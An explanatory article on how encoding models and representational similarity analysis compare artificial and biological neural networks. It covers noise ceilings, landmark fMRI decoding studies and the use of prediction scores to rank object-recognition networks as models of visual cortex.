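# Encoding models and representational similarity as standards for understanding neural networks

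## What does it mean to judge understanding by prediction?

Encoding models and representational similarity analysis both compare a model with the activity of a neural network, biological or artificial. An encoding model predicts how strongly each neuron will respond to a stimulus, such as a picture or a sound. Representational similarity analysis measures whether stimuli that evoke similar responses in one system also do so in another. Neuroscientists developed both methods to study brains, and they often take a good score as a sign that they understand the neurons. Researchers who study artificial neural networks (programs made of many simple units with adjustable connections) have since adopted the methods and much of this standard for understanding. Whether a good score shows understanding depends partly on what understanding means, since knowing what a system will do is different from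 knowing how it does it.

### Units, responses and representations

Suppose an experimenter shows 100 pictures to a monkey while recording from 50 neurons in its visual cortex. She shows each picture several times and averages each neuron's firing rate over the repeats. The result is a response matrix, a table with one row per picture and one column per neuron. Each column represents one unit, which in this case is a neuron. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, a unit is a voxel, a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons. In an artificial network, it is an artificial neuron, whose activity is a number that the program computes. The experimenter can run the same 100 pictures through an artificial network and record the activity of 500 units in one of its layers. This gives her a second response matrix, with the same pictures as rows and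 the 500 artificial units as columns.

Each row of the matrix is a pattern of activity across units, and that pattern is the picture's representation at that stage of the system. In this thin sense, every stimulus that evokes activity at a stage has a representation there. Many neuroscientists use the word more strictly. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, hold that a pattern represents something only if later neurons use the information in it and this use contributes to behaviour. Experimenters can test for such use by altering the activity and observing the animal's behaviour. A score computed from response matrices alone can only measure representation in the thin sense.

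An encoding model predicts activity from the stimulus, such as the 50 firing rates from a picture. A decoding model usually does the reverse, using the 50 firing rates to work out something about the picture, such as whether it contains a face. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen note that a decoding model would ideally predict what downstream neurons or the animal do next. In practice, most decoders predict the stimulus instead, so they are useful for finding out what information the activity contains, but they don't model any process in the brain.

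Encoding and decoding can give very different verdicts on the same neurons. In 2026 Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, expressed the difference in information theory. Let s be a feature of the stimulus and r the neural response. The entropy H measures how variable a quantity is, in bits, and the mutual information I(s;r) measures how many bits the response and the feature reveal about each other. Then

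- sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the feature's variability that the response captures, which researchers often approximate by how well a decoding model performs;
- specificity = I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the response's variability that the feature accounts for, which they often approximate by how well an encoding model performs.

Suppose half of the 100 pictures contain a face, and the 50 neurons respond to each picture with a distinct, perfectly repeatable pattern. Whether a picture contains a face is 1 bit of information, and a good enough decoder recovers all of it, so sensitivity is 1. But the response can be any of 100 equally likely patterns, which carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so specificity is 1/6.6, or about 0.15. An experimenter could decode faces from these neurons without error and still be unable to predict most of what they do. Encoding is the more demanding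 test for someone who wants to know how a neuron will respond.

### The neuron as an unknown function

The habit of judging knowledge by prediction comes from sensory neuroscience. In *Complete Functional Characterization of Sensory Neurons by System Identification*, Wu, David and Gallant (2006) contrast system identification with the classical approach, in which each experiment tests a particular hypothesis about what a neuron codes for. In system identification, the experimenter treats the neuron as an unknown function, y = f(x), where x is the stimulus (including its recent past) and y is the response. They record many pairs of x and y and estimate f by regression, usually with prior assumptions about which functions are plausible.

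She typically fits the model to about 90% of the recordings and keeps the rest back. The fitted model then predicts the responses in the reserved part, and its score is the correlation between predicted and observed responses. The square of that correlation is the share of the variance in the responses that the model explains. Even a perfect model would explain less than 100%, because a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies each time. Many researchers therefore count only the explainable variance, the part that a model could in principle predict given the noise and the amount of data. A predictivity score is any such measure of how well an encoding model predicts activity on stimuli not used in the fitting.

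Judging models by prediction appealed to people partly because a numerical score shows how wrong a model is, as well as whether it is wrong. Testing on reserved data also reveals when a model has memorised the noise in its training data, which matters most for models with many adjustable parameters. Laboratories with quite different theories can test their models on the same reserved data to see which predicts better. Wu and colleagues treat the better predictor as the better model and favour the simpler one only when the two predict about equally well. They also consider failures useful, because the responses a model misses indicate where to improve it.

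The same review acknowledges a drawback of ranking models by how well they predict. Flexible models such as artificial neural networks can capture response properties that simple ones miss, but they are hard to interpret, and neurophysiologists had rarely used them for that reason. Applied literally, the ranking rule would place a network that nobody can interpret above a simple, easily understood filter whenever the network predicted better.

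### How much of early vision could the models predict?

Carandini, Demb and colleagues stated a strong version of this standard in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (2005): "The ultimate test of our knowledge of the visual system is prediction." They meant predicting responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural scenes. They then assessed how well existing models did this at successive stages of the visual pathway.

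They began with the retina, where the usual model of an output cell has three steps. It multiplies recent light intensities by a set of weights and adds up the products. It passes the sum through a fixed curve, because a firing rate cannot fall below zero or rise without limit. It then generates spikes at random at the resulting rate. In their worked example, the experimenters recorded a guinea pig retinal cell's responses to 100 seconds of randomly flickering light and used them to estimate the weights and the curve. They then showed the cell a new flicker sequence 20 times and averaged its responses. The model captured 81% of the variance in this average.

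The review's general estimate of about 80% for the retina is based on that figure, which comes from one cell and one kind of artificial stimulus, at the same contrast in fitting and testing. The authors warn that the model's performance would degrade quickly if almost any aspect of the stimulus changed. Most retinal studies had not tried to predict responses to natural movies.

The next stage, the lateral geniculate nucleus, relays signals from the retina to the cortex. Researchers had tested models of its neurons on movies, including clips from Disney's *Tarzan* and footage from a camera on the head of a cat roaming a forest. A model with fixed weights predicted when a neuron would fire but not how strongly. A model that also adjusted its sensitivity according to local brightness and contrast did better. The comparison was fair because the experimenters had set nearly all the parameters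 in both models from responses to simple striped patterns, leaving only two to fit to the movies. Predicting responses to a new kind of stimulus in this way is a much harder test than predicting responses to more of the same kind, so success is more convincing.

The results were poorer in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. Stephen David, Jack Gallant and their coworkers recorded V1 neurons during movies that imitated the input a neuron would receive as an animal looked around a natural scene. Their first model predicted about 20% of the total variance. A related model, scored only against explainable variance, reached about 40%, though Carandini and colleagues put the figure at 35% in their conclusions. David's group also found that a model fitted to one class of stimuli predicted new responses to that class better than responses to another class. In V4, an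 area further along the visual pathway, Gallant estimated in unpublished work that a model that did not try to capture the timing of responses predicted about 10% of explainable variance.

The scores fall from roughly 80 to 40 to 10%. The direction of that decline is probably right, but its steepness is less certain because the scores measure different things. The retinal score is a share of the variance in averaged responses to flicker, while the cortical scores are shares of the explainable variance in responses to natural images. The authors list these differences in stimuli, timescale and measure of quality as obstacles to comparing models across stages.

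Bruno Olshausen and David Field reached a more pessimistic figure for V1 by also considering how much of the neuron population had been studied. Experimenters who record with electrodes tend to find the cells that fire most. Estimates of the brain's energy use imply that the average cortical neuron fires about once a second or less, yet many published studies describe cells with background rates well above that. Olshausen and Field inferred that experimenters might have missed as much as 60% of the population. In a talk, *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, Olshausen multiplied the roughly 40% of cells studied by the 30% to 40% of variance explained to get 12% to 16%, which leaves about 85% of V1's function unaccounted for.

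This rough calculation counts every neglected neuron as completely unexplained, which may be too harsh if some of them behave like the familiar ones. But a later survey of some 60,000 neurons in the visual areas of the mouse suggests that the worry about sampling was justified. According to Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds*, fewer than 10% responded as the textbook model describes. The Allen Institute, whose scientists ran the survey, reported that about another third did not respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment. A model can therefore score well on a well-chosen sample of neurons even if we don't understand most of the tissue.

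### Information, arrangement and mechanism

All of these percentages concern what neurons do. People who cite them, or modern counterparts such as the public benchmark Brain-Score, often want to draw conclusions about how the neurons do it. At least three claims are involved, and each needs different evidence.

Successful decoding supports the claim that a system carries certain information, but it can mislead. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain registers the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones green, a neural response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. The presence of information also does not show that the brain uses it, since activity can spill over into an area that has no part in the task.

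Another claim is that two systems arrange stimuli alike, so that pictures that evoke similar patterns in one also evoke similar patterns in the other. Representational similarity analysis tests this by comparing distances between the rows of the two response matrices. This comparison provides little information about individual units. As Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen explain, very different sets of tuning properties can produce the same distances, because rotating all the patterns together changes what every unit responds to but preserves the distances. A high predictivity score supports the related conclusion that some weighted combination of the model's features varies across stimuli much as the recorded activity does.

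The most ambitious claim is that two systems work by the same mechanism. A mechanism consists of a system's parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces the system's behaviour. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and machine learning, gives the example of holding the eyes still. The proposed mechanism is a network of neurons that connect back to one another, which allows the network to sustain a steady level of activity for each eye position. To test such a proposal, researchers need to change part of the system, for instance by silencing some neurons, and see what depends on it. The essay uses a medical example to show why they need to intervene. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use the headaches to predict that a patient's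 Parkinson's symptoms will ease, but treating the headaches would not affect those symptoms.

In artificial networks, the usual form of mechanistic explanation is the circuit, a set of connected units or features that carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a toy network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one is on. Hidden unit A adds the two inputs. Hidden unit B adds them, subtracts 1, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The final output is A minus twice B. When one input is on, A is 1 and B is 0, so the output is 1. When both are on, A is 2 and B is 1, so the output is 0. The circuit explanation is that A counts the active inputs while B detects when both are on and cancels A's contribution. This explanation also implies that silencing B will raise the output for two active inputs from 0 to 2 and leave the other outputs unchanged.

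In a second network, unit C outputs the first input minus the second, and unit D outputs the second minus the first. Both replace negative results with 0, and the final output is C plus D. This network also gives the right answer in all four cases, so each network's output predicts the other's perfectly. But silencing D abolishes the response only when the second input alone is on, whereas silencing A or B alone never abolishes the response in just that case. The hidden units also carry different information. When only one input is on, the values of C and D show which one it is, but the values of A and B do not.

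For real neurons, Carandini and colleagues distinguish the question "What does this neuron compute?" from "How does this neuron give this response?" They offer their predictive models as answers to the first question and guides to the second. One of the most successful of these models, proposed by David Heeger in 1992, divides a V1 cell's summed input by the activity of the cells around it. The division accounts for, among other things, the way a pattern that evokes no response by itself can weaken a cell's response to its preferred stimulus. Heeger attributed the division to inhibition from neighbouring cells, but proponents of the model later came to prefer a very different physiological explanation, in which signals arriving from the lateral geniculate nucleus weaken with use. The model's arithmetic, and therefore its predictions, stayed more or less the same.

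## How do encoding models and representational similarity analysis work?

Heeger wrote his equation for cells in V1. Most encoding models follow a more general procedure, which works for neurons, voxels or artificial units and lets the experimenter change the description of the stimulus while keeping everything else the same. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without fitting one to the other. The two methods can give quite different results for the same pair of systems, and an example with four stimuli can show why.

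### Features and weights

An encoding model starts from features, which are numbers that describe each stimulus. For a picture, they might be the brightness at each point, the strength of the edges at each position and angle, or a 1 or 0 for whether the picture contains a face. They can also be the activities of the units in an artificial network that has processed the picture. Most of the model's theoretical assumptions are in the choice of features. Soto and Ashby (2023), in *Encoding Models in Neuroimaging*, explain that the step from stimulus to features is usually highly nonlinear, while the step from features to recorded activity is usually a simple weighted sum. Only the weights need fitting, which can then be done with linear regression. Researchers often fit several models with different features to the same recordings to find out which features each brain region is sensitive to.

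The experimenter with 100 pictures, 50 neurons and 500 artificial units wants to know how well the artificial units predict the neurons. She sets 10 pictures aside and arranges the data for the other 90 in two tables. X holds the features (90 rows, 500 columns) and Y holds the neural responses (90 rows, 50 columns). After subtracting the mean from each column, she looks for a 500-by-50 table of weights, W, that brings XW as close as possible to Y. Each column of W contains the 500 weights for one neuron.

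Ordinary regression chooses the weights with the smallest squared error. Here, though, each neuron has 500 weights and only 90 responses to fit, so infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the responses exactly, and most of them would do badly on a new picture. Ridge regression settles the matter by penalising large weights. For each neuron it minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights,

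where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The weights that achieve this are

W = (X′X + λI)⁻¹ X′Y.

X′ is X with its rows and columns exchanged, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and the exponent −1 means matrix inversion. In this example X′X has no inverse, because it is a 500-by-500 matrix built from only 90 pictures. Adding λ to every entry on its diagonal guarantees that an inverse exists.

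With a single feature x and a single response y, the formula reduces to w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σxy is 30 and Σx² is 10, the weight is 3 without a penalty and 2 when λ is 5, and it approaches 0 as λ grows. The smaller weight fits the responses to the 90 pictures a little worse but often predicts responses to new pictures better, since large weights tend to come from fitting noise. To choose λ, the experimenter fits the weights on one part of the 90 pictures using several values of λ, then keeps the value that best predicts responses to the rest. She leaves the 10 reserved pictures out of this choice so that they remain a fair test.

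In *Representational models* (2017), Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte argued that the penalty on the weights is part of the hypothesis being tested. Penalising squared weights is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that the weights come from a bell curve centred on zero. Two experimenters who use the same features with different penalties are therefore testing different claims about the neurons.

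The experimenter then multiplies the features of the 10 reserved pictures by W to predict each neuron's response to each picture. She correlates each neuron's predicted responses with its recorded ones. A correlation across 10 pictures is unreliable, so she repeats the procedure ten times, reserving a different tenth of the pictures each time, and averages the results. Testing on repeat recordings of the pictures used to fit W would show only whether the model had fitted noise, whereas testing on new pictures also shows whether the features describe what the neuron responds to more generally.

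### Estimating the noise ceiling

Suppose the average correlation is 0.60. Whether that is good depends on how reliable the recordings are. Let σ_s² be the variance across pictures of a neuron's repeatable response, and σ_η² the variance of the noise on a single showing. Averaging n showings divides the noise variance by n, so the best correlation any model could achieve with the averaged responses is

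noise ceiling = √( σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_η²/n) ).

If σ_s² is 1, σ_η² is 5 and the experimenter shows each picture 10 times, the ceiling is √(1/1.5), or 0.82. Dividing the model's score of 0.60 by 0.82 gives 0.73, its score relative to the ceiling. With 20 showings, the ceiling would be 0.89 and the same model would score about 0.66, but its score relative to the ceiling would still be 0.73. Dividing by the ceiling therefore lets researchers compare scores from recordings of different quality.

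The experimenter doesn't know either variance, so she has to estimate the ceiling from her repeats. She can split the 10 showings at random into two groups of five, average each group, and compute the correlation r between the two averages across pictures. Each group's average has twice the noise variance of the full average, which the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for. The square root of the corrected value is the estimated ceiling. In the example, r would be about 0.50, which gives √(1/1.5) again. She repeats this for many random splits and averages the estimates. Alternatively, she can measure the variance of the responses to each picture between showings, divide it by n, and subtract the result from the total variance of the averaged responses to get the signal variance.

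The square root is easy to forget. Before that step, the value is 0.67, the maximum share of variance a model can explain. An experimenter who mistook it for the highest possible correlation would report 0.60/0.67, or 0.90, and conclude that the model had almost nothing left to explain. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, credit van Bree and colleagues with drawing attention to this mistake in 2025.

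Maier and colleagues also examined the estimators' errors. They derived formulas for four common estimators, described a fifth geometrically, and checked the results on simulated recordings, for which they knew the true ceiling. If the underlying response is the same on every repeat and there are enough stimuli, both methods above come close to the true ceiling, though the split-half method also needs the noise to be the same on every repeat. If the underlying response changes between repeats, both estimates are too low, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

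Such changes are likely when the "repeats" come from different people. In an extreme case, a voxel might respond only to faces in one person and only to landscapes in another, with no noise in either. The two sets of responses would be negatively correlated, and both methods above would put the ceiling at zero because they count a negative result as zero. But an encoding model with separate weights for each person could predict both sets perfectly.

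Studies that use films or stories often face this problem, since each participant usually watches or listens only once. A common way to estimate the ceiling is to correlate each person's recording with the average of everyone else's. Maier and colleagues found that when people's underlying responses differ, this estimate settles below the true ceiling, however many people take part. Including the person in the average raises the estimate and normally makes it an upper bound if the underlying responses are identical. But in their simulations of differing responses, even this higher estimate fell below the true ceiling once there were about eight or more participants.

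A more elaborate estimate, which Brain-Score uses, trains a regression to predict one person's recording from the others' and extrapolates to an infinite number of people. In principle it can reach the true ceiling even when people differ. But each extra person adds hundreds of predictors, and a recording of limited length has too little data to fit so many weights accurately. In the simulations the estimate levelled off far below the true ceiling, which may be why researchers frequently report models that score above ceilings estimated this way.

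Noise ceilings can also be too high. Noise that several repeats share, such as a slow drift in the scanner, looks like signal and inflates all the estimates. With few stimuli, ceilings also tend to be too high for units with a weak signal, because estimates of signal variance that fall below zero by chance are raised to zero, while those that are too high by chance are not lowered.

The evidence from real recordings is weaker than that from simulations. Maier and colleagues used scans of one person who saw 100 images 12 times, electrical recordings from the scalp of another who saw 200 images 80 times, and scans of 16 people watching an episode of *Sherlock*. The estimates changed with the number of repeats much as the formulas predicted. But nobody knows the true ceilings for these recordings, and simulations with quite different true ceilings produced the same curves. When an estimate is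 only a lower bound, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. For the model above, the interval would be 0.60 to 0.73.

### Identifying pictures and words from brain scans

*Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (Kay, Naselaris and colleagues, 2008) was an early paper to show what encoding models could do. Two of its authors viewed 1,750 photographs in a scanner, and the team fitted a model to each voxel in the early visual areas V1, V2 and V3. Each model's features were the outputs of Gabor wavelets, filters that each respond to stripes of a particular width and angle at a particular place in the picture. Soto and Ashby report that a closely related model from 2009 had 10,921 features.

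The participants next saw 120 new photographs. The team used the fitted models to predict the pattern of activity each photograph should evoke, then matched each measured pattern to the photograph whose predicted pattern correlated best with it. This identified 110 of the 120 photographs (92%) for one participant and 86 (72%) for the other, compared with 0.8% expected from guessing. Those results used measured patterns averaged over 13 showings. From single showings, the team identified 51% and 32%. Their estimates of the noise ceiling suggested that the gap between the two participants came from noise in the scans.

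The method also worked with more candidates and after a delay. When the number of candidate pictures rose from 100 to 1,000, accuracy for the better participant fell only from 92% to 82%. About two months after the first scans, the same participant's models identified 99 of another 120 new pictures. The method tended to confuse pictures that looked alike, as one would expect if noise were the main cause of the errors.

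These percentages measure how often the model identified the right picture, not how much variance it explained. An identification is correct if the picture's predicted pattern matches the measured one better than the other 119 predicted patterns do. Small amounts of information from many voxels can add up to a correct choice even if the model predicts each voxel only moderately well. So the result is strong evidence that the features capture something about these areas, but it doesn't show that the model explains 92% of what those areas do.

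Kay and colleagues also compared the full model with a simpler one that used only the position and size of the region each voxel responds to. They estimated that accuracy would fall to 10% at about 130,000 candidate pictures for the simple model and about 3 billion for the full one, on average across the two participants. They had tested no more than 1,000 candidates, so the second figure in particular is a very long extrapolation. The comparison still indicates that these voxels' responses depend on the angle and width of the stripes, as well as their position.

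Two months later, Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008) applied the approach to meaning in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*. Nine people saw 60 nouns with matching pictures, each noun six times. Five nouns came from each of 12 categories, such as animals, tools and vegetables. The features came from text alone. The team counted how often each noun appeared alongside each of 25 verbs, such as "eat", "push" and "hear", in a collection of a trillion words. "Celery", for example, had a value of 0.84 for "eat".

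The predicted activity of voxel v for word w was

y_v = Σ c_vi f_i(w),

where f_i(w) is the word's value for verb i, and c_vi is a weight that multiple regression estimates. To test the model, the team trained it on 58 nouns, predicted the scans for the remaining two, and checked whether it could tell which scan belonged to which noun. They did this for every possible pair. The average accuracy was 0.77, against 0.50 for guessing, and it ranged from 0.68 to 0.85 across participants. When they also removed from the training set every noun in the same categories as the two test words, accuracy was still 0.70.

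When the two test words came from the same category, such as celery and corn, accuracy fell to 0.62. Much of the model's success must therefore have come from telling broad categories apart, which many sets of features might do. To test this, Mitchell and colleagues replaced the verbs with 115 randomly generated sets of 25 words. The random sets averaged 0.60 and the best reached 0.68, so the verbs had a clear advantage. The researchers took this as support for the idea that the brain partly represents objects through the senses and actions connected with them. Features from a competing theory would have been a harder test than random words, however. The researchers also said they were still far from a causal theory of how the brain forms these representations.

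### Comparing tables of distances

Both of those models needed a set of weights for every voxel. RSA avoids this by comparing the relationships between stimuli. For every pair of pictures, the experimenter measures how different the two activity patterns are, for instance by taking the distance between them or 1 minus their correlation. She enters the results in a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per picture. With 100 pictures there are 100 × 99 / 2, or 4,950, pairs. She makes a similar table for the other system and correlates the two lists of 4,950 values. One system can have 50 neurons and the other 500 artificial units, because both tables are still 100 by 100.

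The idea grew out of a debate about what it takes to represent something. In *Representation is representation of similarities*, Edelman (1998) proposed that a representation needs only to preserve the similarities among objects, which the psychologist Roger Shepard had called a second-order isomorphism in 1968. On this view, the activity a cat evokes should be closer to the activity a dog evokes than to the activity a chair evokes, but it does not have to resemble a cat. Edelman considered the alternative, rebuilding an object's geometry internally, a formidable task, and observed that human vision makes errors even in judging which way a patch of surface faces.

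Edelman studied the match between the world and the mind, but the same comparison works between any two systems that receive the same stimuli. He and his colleagues were also among the first to try it with brain scans. According to the review *Examining Similarity Structure*, they found that the similarities between objects in human visual cortex activity closely resembled people's judgments of how similar the objects looked.

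Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, used dissimilarity matrices to compare two species. They showed people and monkeys the same 92 images of real-world objects and measured activity in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps with recognising objects. According to *Representational maps in the brain*, a review of the field, the human data came from fMRI and the monkey data from recordings of single neurons. There is no sensible way to pair a monkey neuron with a human voxel, but RSA doesn't require it, so the team could compare the 4,186 distances in one species' matrix directly with those in the other's.

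The images formed matching clusters in both species, with faces, bodies and inanimate objects each grouped together. According to MRC CBU's *Object representations match closely between man and monkey*, a page from the Cambridge brain-research unit, the team also calculated how well each image's 91 distances to the other images agreed between the species, which shows where the match is weakest. The unit also reports that neither early visual cortex nor simple computational models produced these clusters. This makes it less likely that the match arose merely because images in the same category share low-level properties such as outline or brightness.

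Early visual areas must contain information about category, because later areas get it from them. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte make this point about the retina, where the information is present but becomes explicit only after several more stages of processing. A dissimilarity matrix helps here because it shows which distinctions are large and which are small, whereas a sufficiently powerful decoder might succeed on either early or later areas.

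Noise makes distances too large on average, because two noisy measurements of the same pattern will differ. To correct for this, an experimenter can measure the difference between two patterns in one half of the recordings and again in the other half, multiply the two differences unit by unit, and add up the products. A real difference appears in both halves, while independent noise averages out. The distances in the table also depend on one another. With 100 pictures, each one contributes to 99 distances. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte found that RSA comes close to its best performance at choosing between models only if the analysis accounts for this dependence.

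### One pair of systems, two verdicts

Suppose system A has two units and responds to four stimuli with the patterns (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). System B is the same except that its first unit responds three times as strongly, so its patterns are (0,0), (3,0), (0,1) and (3,1).

Regression from A predicts B perfectly, with a weight of 3 for the first unit and 1 for the second. Ordinary regression on only the first three stimuli finds the same weights, which correctly predict (3,1) for the held-out fourth. Even a substantial ridge penalty makes little difference to the score. With λ = 1 and all four stimuli, the weights fall to 1.5 and 0.5, so the predictions vary only half as much as they should, but their correlation with B's responses remains 1.

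The squared distances look much less alike.

| Pair of stimuli | Squared distance in A | Squared distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 9 |

The correlation between the two columns is only about 0.59. In A, stimulus 1 is equally far from stimuli 2 and 3. In B, its squared distance to stimulus 2 is nine times its squared distance to stimulus 3. Regression can undo this change by rescaling each axis separately, but RSA can't, because it compares the relative sizes of the distances. If B had tripled both units, every squared distance would be nine times as large as in A, and the correlation would be 1.

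The size of the disagreement depends partly on how the experimenter compares the tables. If she correlates the ranks of the distances instead of their values, as many users of RSA do, the correlation is about 0.87. The pairs furthest apart in A are also furthest apart in B, and ranking discards how much further apart they are.

Whether the stretch should count depends on the noise. If B's two units are equally noisy, a later stage of processing can distinguish stimulus 1 from stimulus 2 much more easily than from stimulus 3, whereas in A the two tasks are equally hard. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the distance matrix as capturing which distinctions a representation emphasises, and by that standard the two systems differ. But if the noise in B's first unit is three times as large, the two tasks are equally hard in B as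 well. Dividing each unit's responses by its noise before computing distances would then turn B's distance matrix into A's, and RSA would lead to the same conclusion as regression.

The freedom that helps regression here can also make a good fit too easy to get. Suppose A had a third unit that responded (0,1,1,0) to the four stimuli, so that it was active when exactly one of the other two was. Regression would then have three weights and an intercept, enough to fit any four responses exactly. For example, an intercept of 7 and weights of −4.5, −1.5 and −0.5 reproduce the responses 7, 2, 5 and 1, which were chosen at random and have nothing to do with A.

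A held-out test shows this. If the experimenter fits only the first three responses, many sets of weights still fit perfectly, but their predictions for the fourth response can be any number. Ridge regression with a very small penalty picks the set with the smallest weights, which predicts about 4.7, while the actual response was 1. The experimenter with 500 artificial units and 90 pictures has the same problem, so a good fit to those 90 pictures would be no evidence that the weights can predict responses to new ones.

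In the enlarged system, the four patterns are (0,0,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,0), and the squared distance between every pair is 2. Because these distances don't vary, the correlation that RSA computes is undefined. Regression can fit any response because the system separates all four stimuli equally well, but the same property leaves RSA with no differences between distances to compare.

### What the fitted weights reveal

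An encoding model gives each unit a weight for every feature, and it is sometimes reasonable to read these weights as a description of what the unit responds to. For example, from the weights for one voxel in V1, Kay and colleagues showed that it responded to a region just below the horizontal midline on the left side of the visual field, preferred fine detail, and had little preference for any one angle.

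Correlated features make such readings much less reliable. Imagine a neuron whose response is always twice the value of feature 1, and a set of pictures in which feature 2 always has the same value as feature 1. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all predict the neuron perfectly. Ridge regression favours 1 and 1 because that pair has the smallest sum of squares. Someone who read the weights literally would conclude that the neuron uses both features equally. New pictures from the same set would not reveal the mistake, but a picture in which feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0 would, because the model predicts 1 and the neuron's response is 2.

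Kriegeskorte and Douglas warned in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (2019) that correlated features and the penalty both make weights hard to interpret. This applies to the word study, where the weights for "eat" were large in a region that other researchers had linked to taste. That result fits the theory well, but nouns that often appear with "eat" probably often appear with "taste" too, and with 58 nouns to train on, the regression had limited ability to separate the two.

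It is usually safer to compare whole models than to read individual weights. To test whether the angle and width of stripes mattered, Kay and colleagues fitted a model without those features. It identified pictures much less well, which shows that the features add information that position alone doesn't provide. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, since removing a feature doesn't worsen identification if another feature duplicates it.

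### How the two methods are related

Although their procedures look so different, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte showed that encoding models and RSA depend on the same summary of the data. To obtain it, take two activity patterns, multiply the responses unit by unit, and add up the products. Doing this for every pair of stimuli, and for each stimulus with itself, gives a table G. (The authors work with a version averaged over units.) The squared distance between stimuli i and j follows directly:

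d²_ij = G_ii + G_jj − 2G_ij.

For stimuli 2 and 4 in the original system A, with patterns (1,0) and (1,1), this is 1 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 1, as in the table above. Centered kernel alignment, a measure popular with researchers who study artificial networks, compares centred versions of G.

The ridge penalty connects encoding models to representational similarity analysis. It amounts to assuming that the weights for every feature come from the same bell curve. If they do, the expected G across many units is proportional to XX′, the table of products between the stimuli's features, so the model predicts that the neurons will arrange the stimuli as its own features do. Without a penalty, a weight of 1,000 is as plausible as a weight of 1, so the features could be stretched in any way and the model predicts no particular arrangement. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte therefore regard the penalty as part of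 the hypothesis.

If B had a thousand units and its weights for A's first feature were consistently three times as large as those for its second, that would be evidence against the assumption of a single bell curve. It would hardly affect a predictivity score, because with enough stimuli the data outweigh the penalty and the predictions remain accurate, but RSA would detect it immediately. The disagreement over the four stimuli therefore comes from how researchers usually score encoding models, and a test that also evaluated the assumption about the weights would reduce it.

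Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte also ran such a test with pattern component modelling, which calculates how probable the recorded activity would be if a model's version of G were correct. In simulations of three experimental designs, it was the most sensitive way to choose between models when its assumptions held. Encoding models and RSA could do about as well when used carefully, so the choice between them often depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. RSA needs no training data for a model with no adjustable parameters. But it discards the identity and position of every unit, so the dissimilarity matrix would be the same if all the neurons in an area exchanged places. An experimenter who wants to map which parts of the cortex respond to which features has to fit an encoding model.

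## How did prediction scores come to rank artificial networks as models of the brain?

The encoding models of the 2000s used features that people had chosen, such as stripe filters or a list of 25 verbs. These features worked less well in the later visual areas, because nobody knew which features the neurons there respond to. In 2014 two groups took features from artificial networks that were good at recognising objects. These networks matched the later areas much better than earlier models, and within a few years researchers were using prediction scores to rank networks as models of the brain.

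### Searching for networks that recognise objects

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded neural activity in two macaques that held their gaze still while pictures appeared for a tenth of a second each. Each of the 5,760 pictures showed an object from one of eight categories, such as boats, chairs or faces, on an unrelated background, and the objects varied in position, size and angle. The team recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT) and 128 in V4, which provides most of IT's input. They measured each site's response as its firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

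They then generated nearly 6,000 candidate models. All were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture and pass the results through a series of layers. The candidates had random filter weights and differed in 57 settings, including the number of layers (one to three) and the size of the region each unit receives input from. The team drew 2,016 candidates at random. A search for networks that categorised objects accurately produced another 2,043, and a search for networks that predicted IT activity produced the remaining 1,876.

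The team scored each network on accuracy and predictivity. To measure accuracy, they trained a simple classifier on the network's output units and tested it on new pictures. To measure predictivity, they fitted an encoding model from the output units to each IT site and took the median, across the 168 sites, of the share of explainable variance predicted.

More accurate networks tended to predict IT better. The correlation between accuracy and predictivity was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those from the search for accuracy. The increase may be partly due to the wider range of accuracies in the search, since a wider range tends to raise a correlation. But accuracy was a much better guide to predictivity than any single design setting. The most accurate networks also predicted IT as well as the networks the team had selected for predicting IT.

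This suggested that a more accurate network would predict IT better, so the team built a larger one with four layers and 1,250 outputs. They selected its design using objects and backgrounds that were not in the test. The network categorised the test pictures about as accurately as a classifier trained on the IT recordings. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below was the best predictor of V4, at 51.7%. Gallant's 2005 estimate for V4 was about 10%, but it came from different pictures and a different kind of model.

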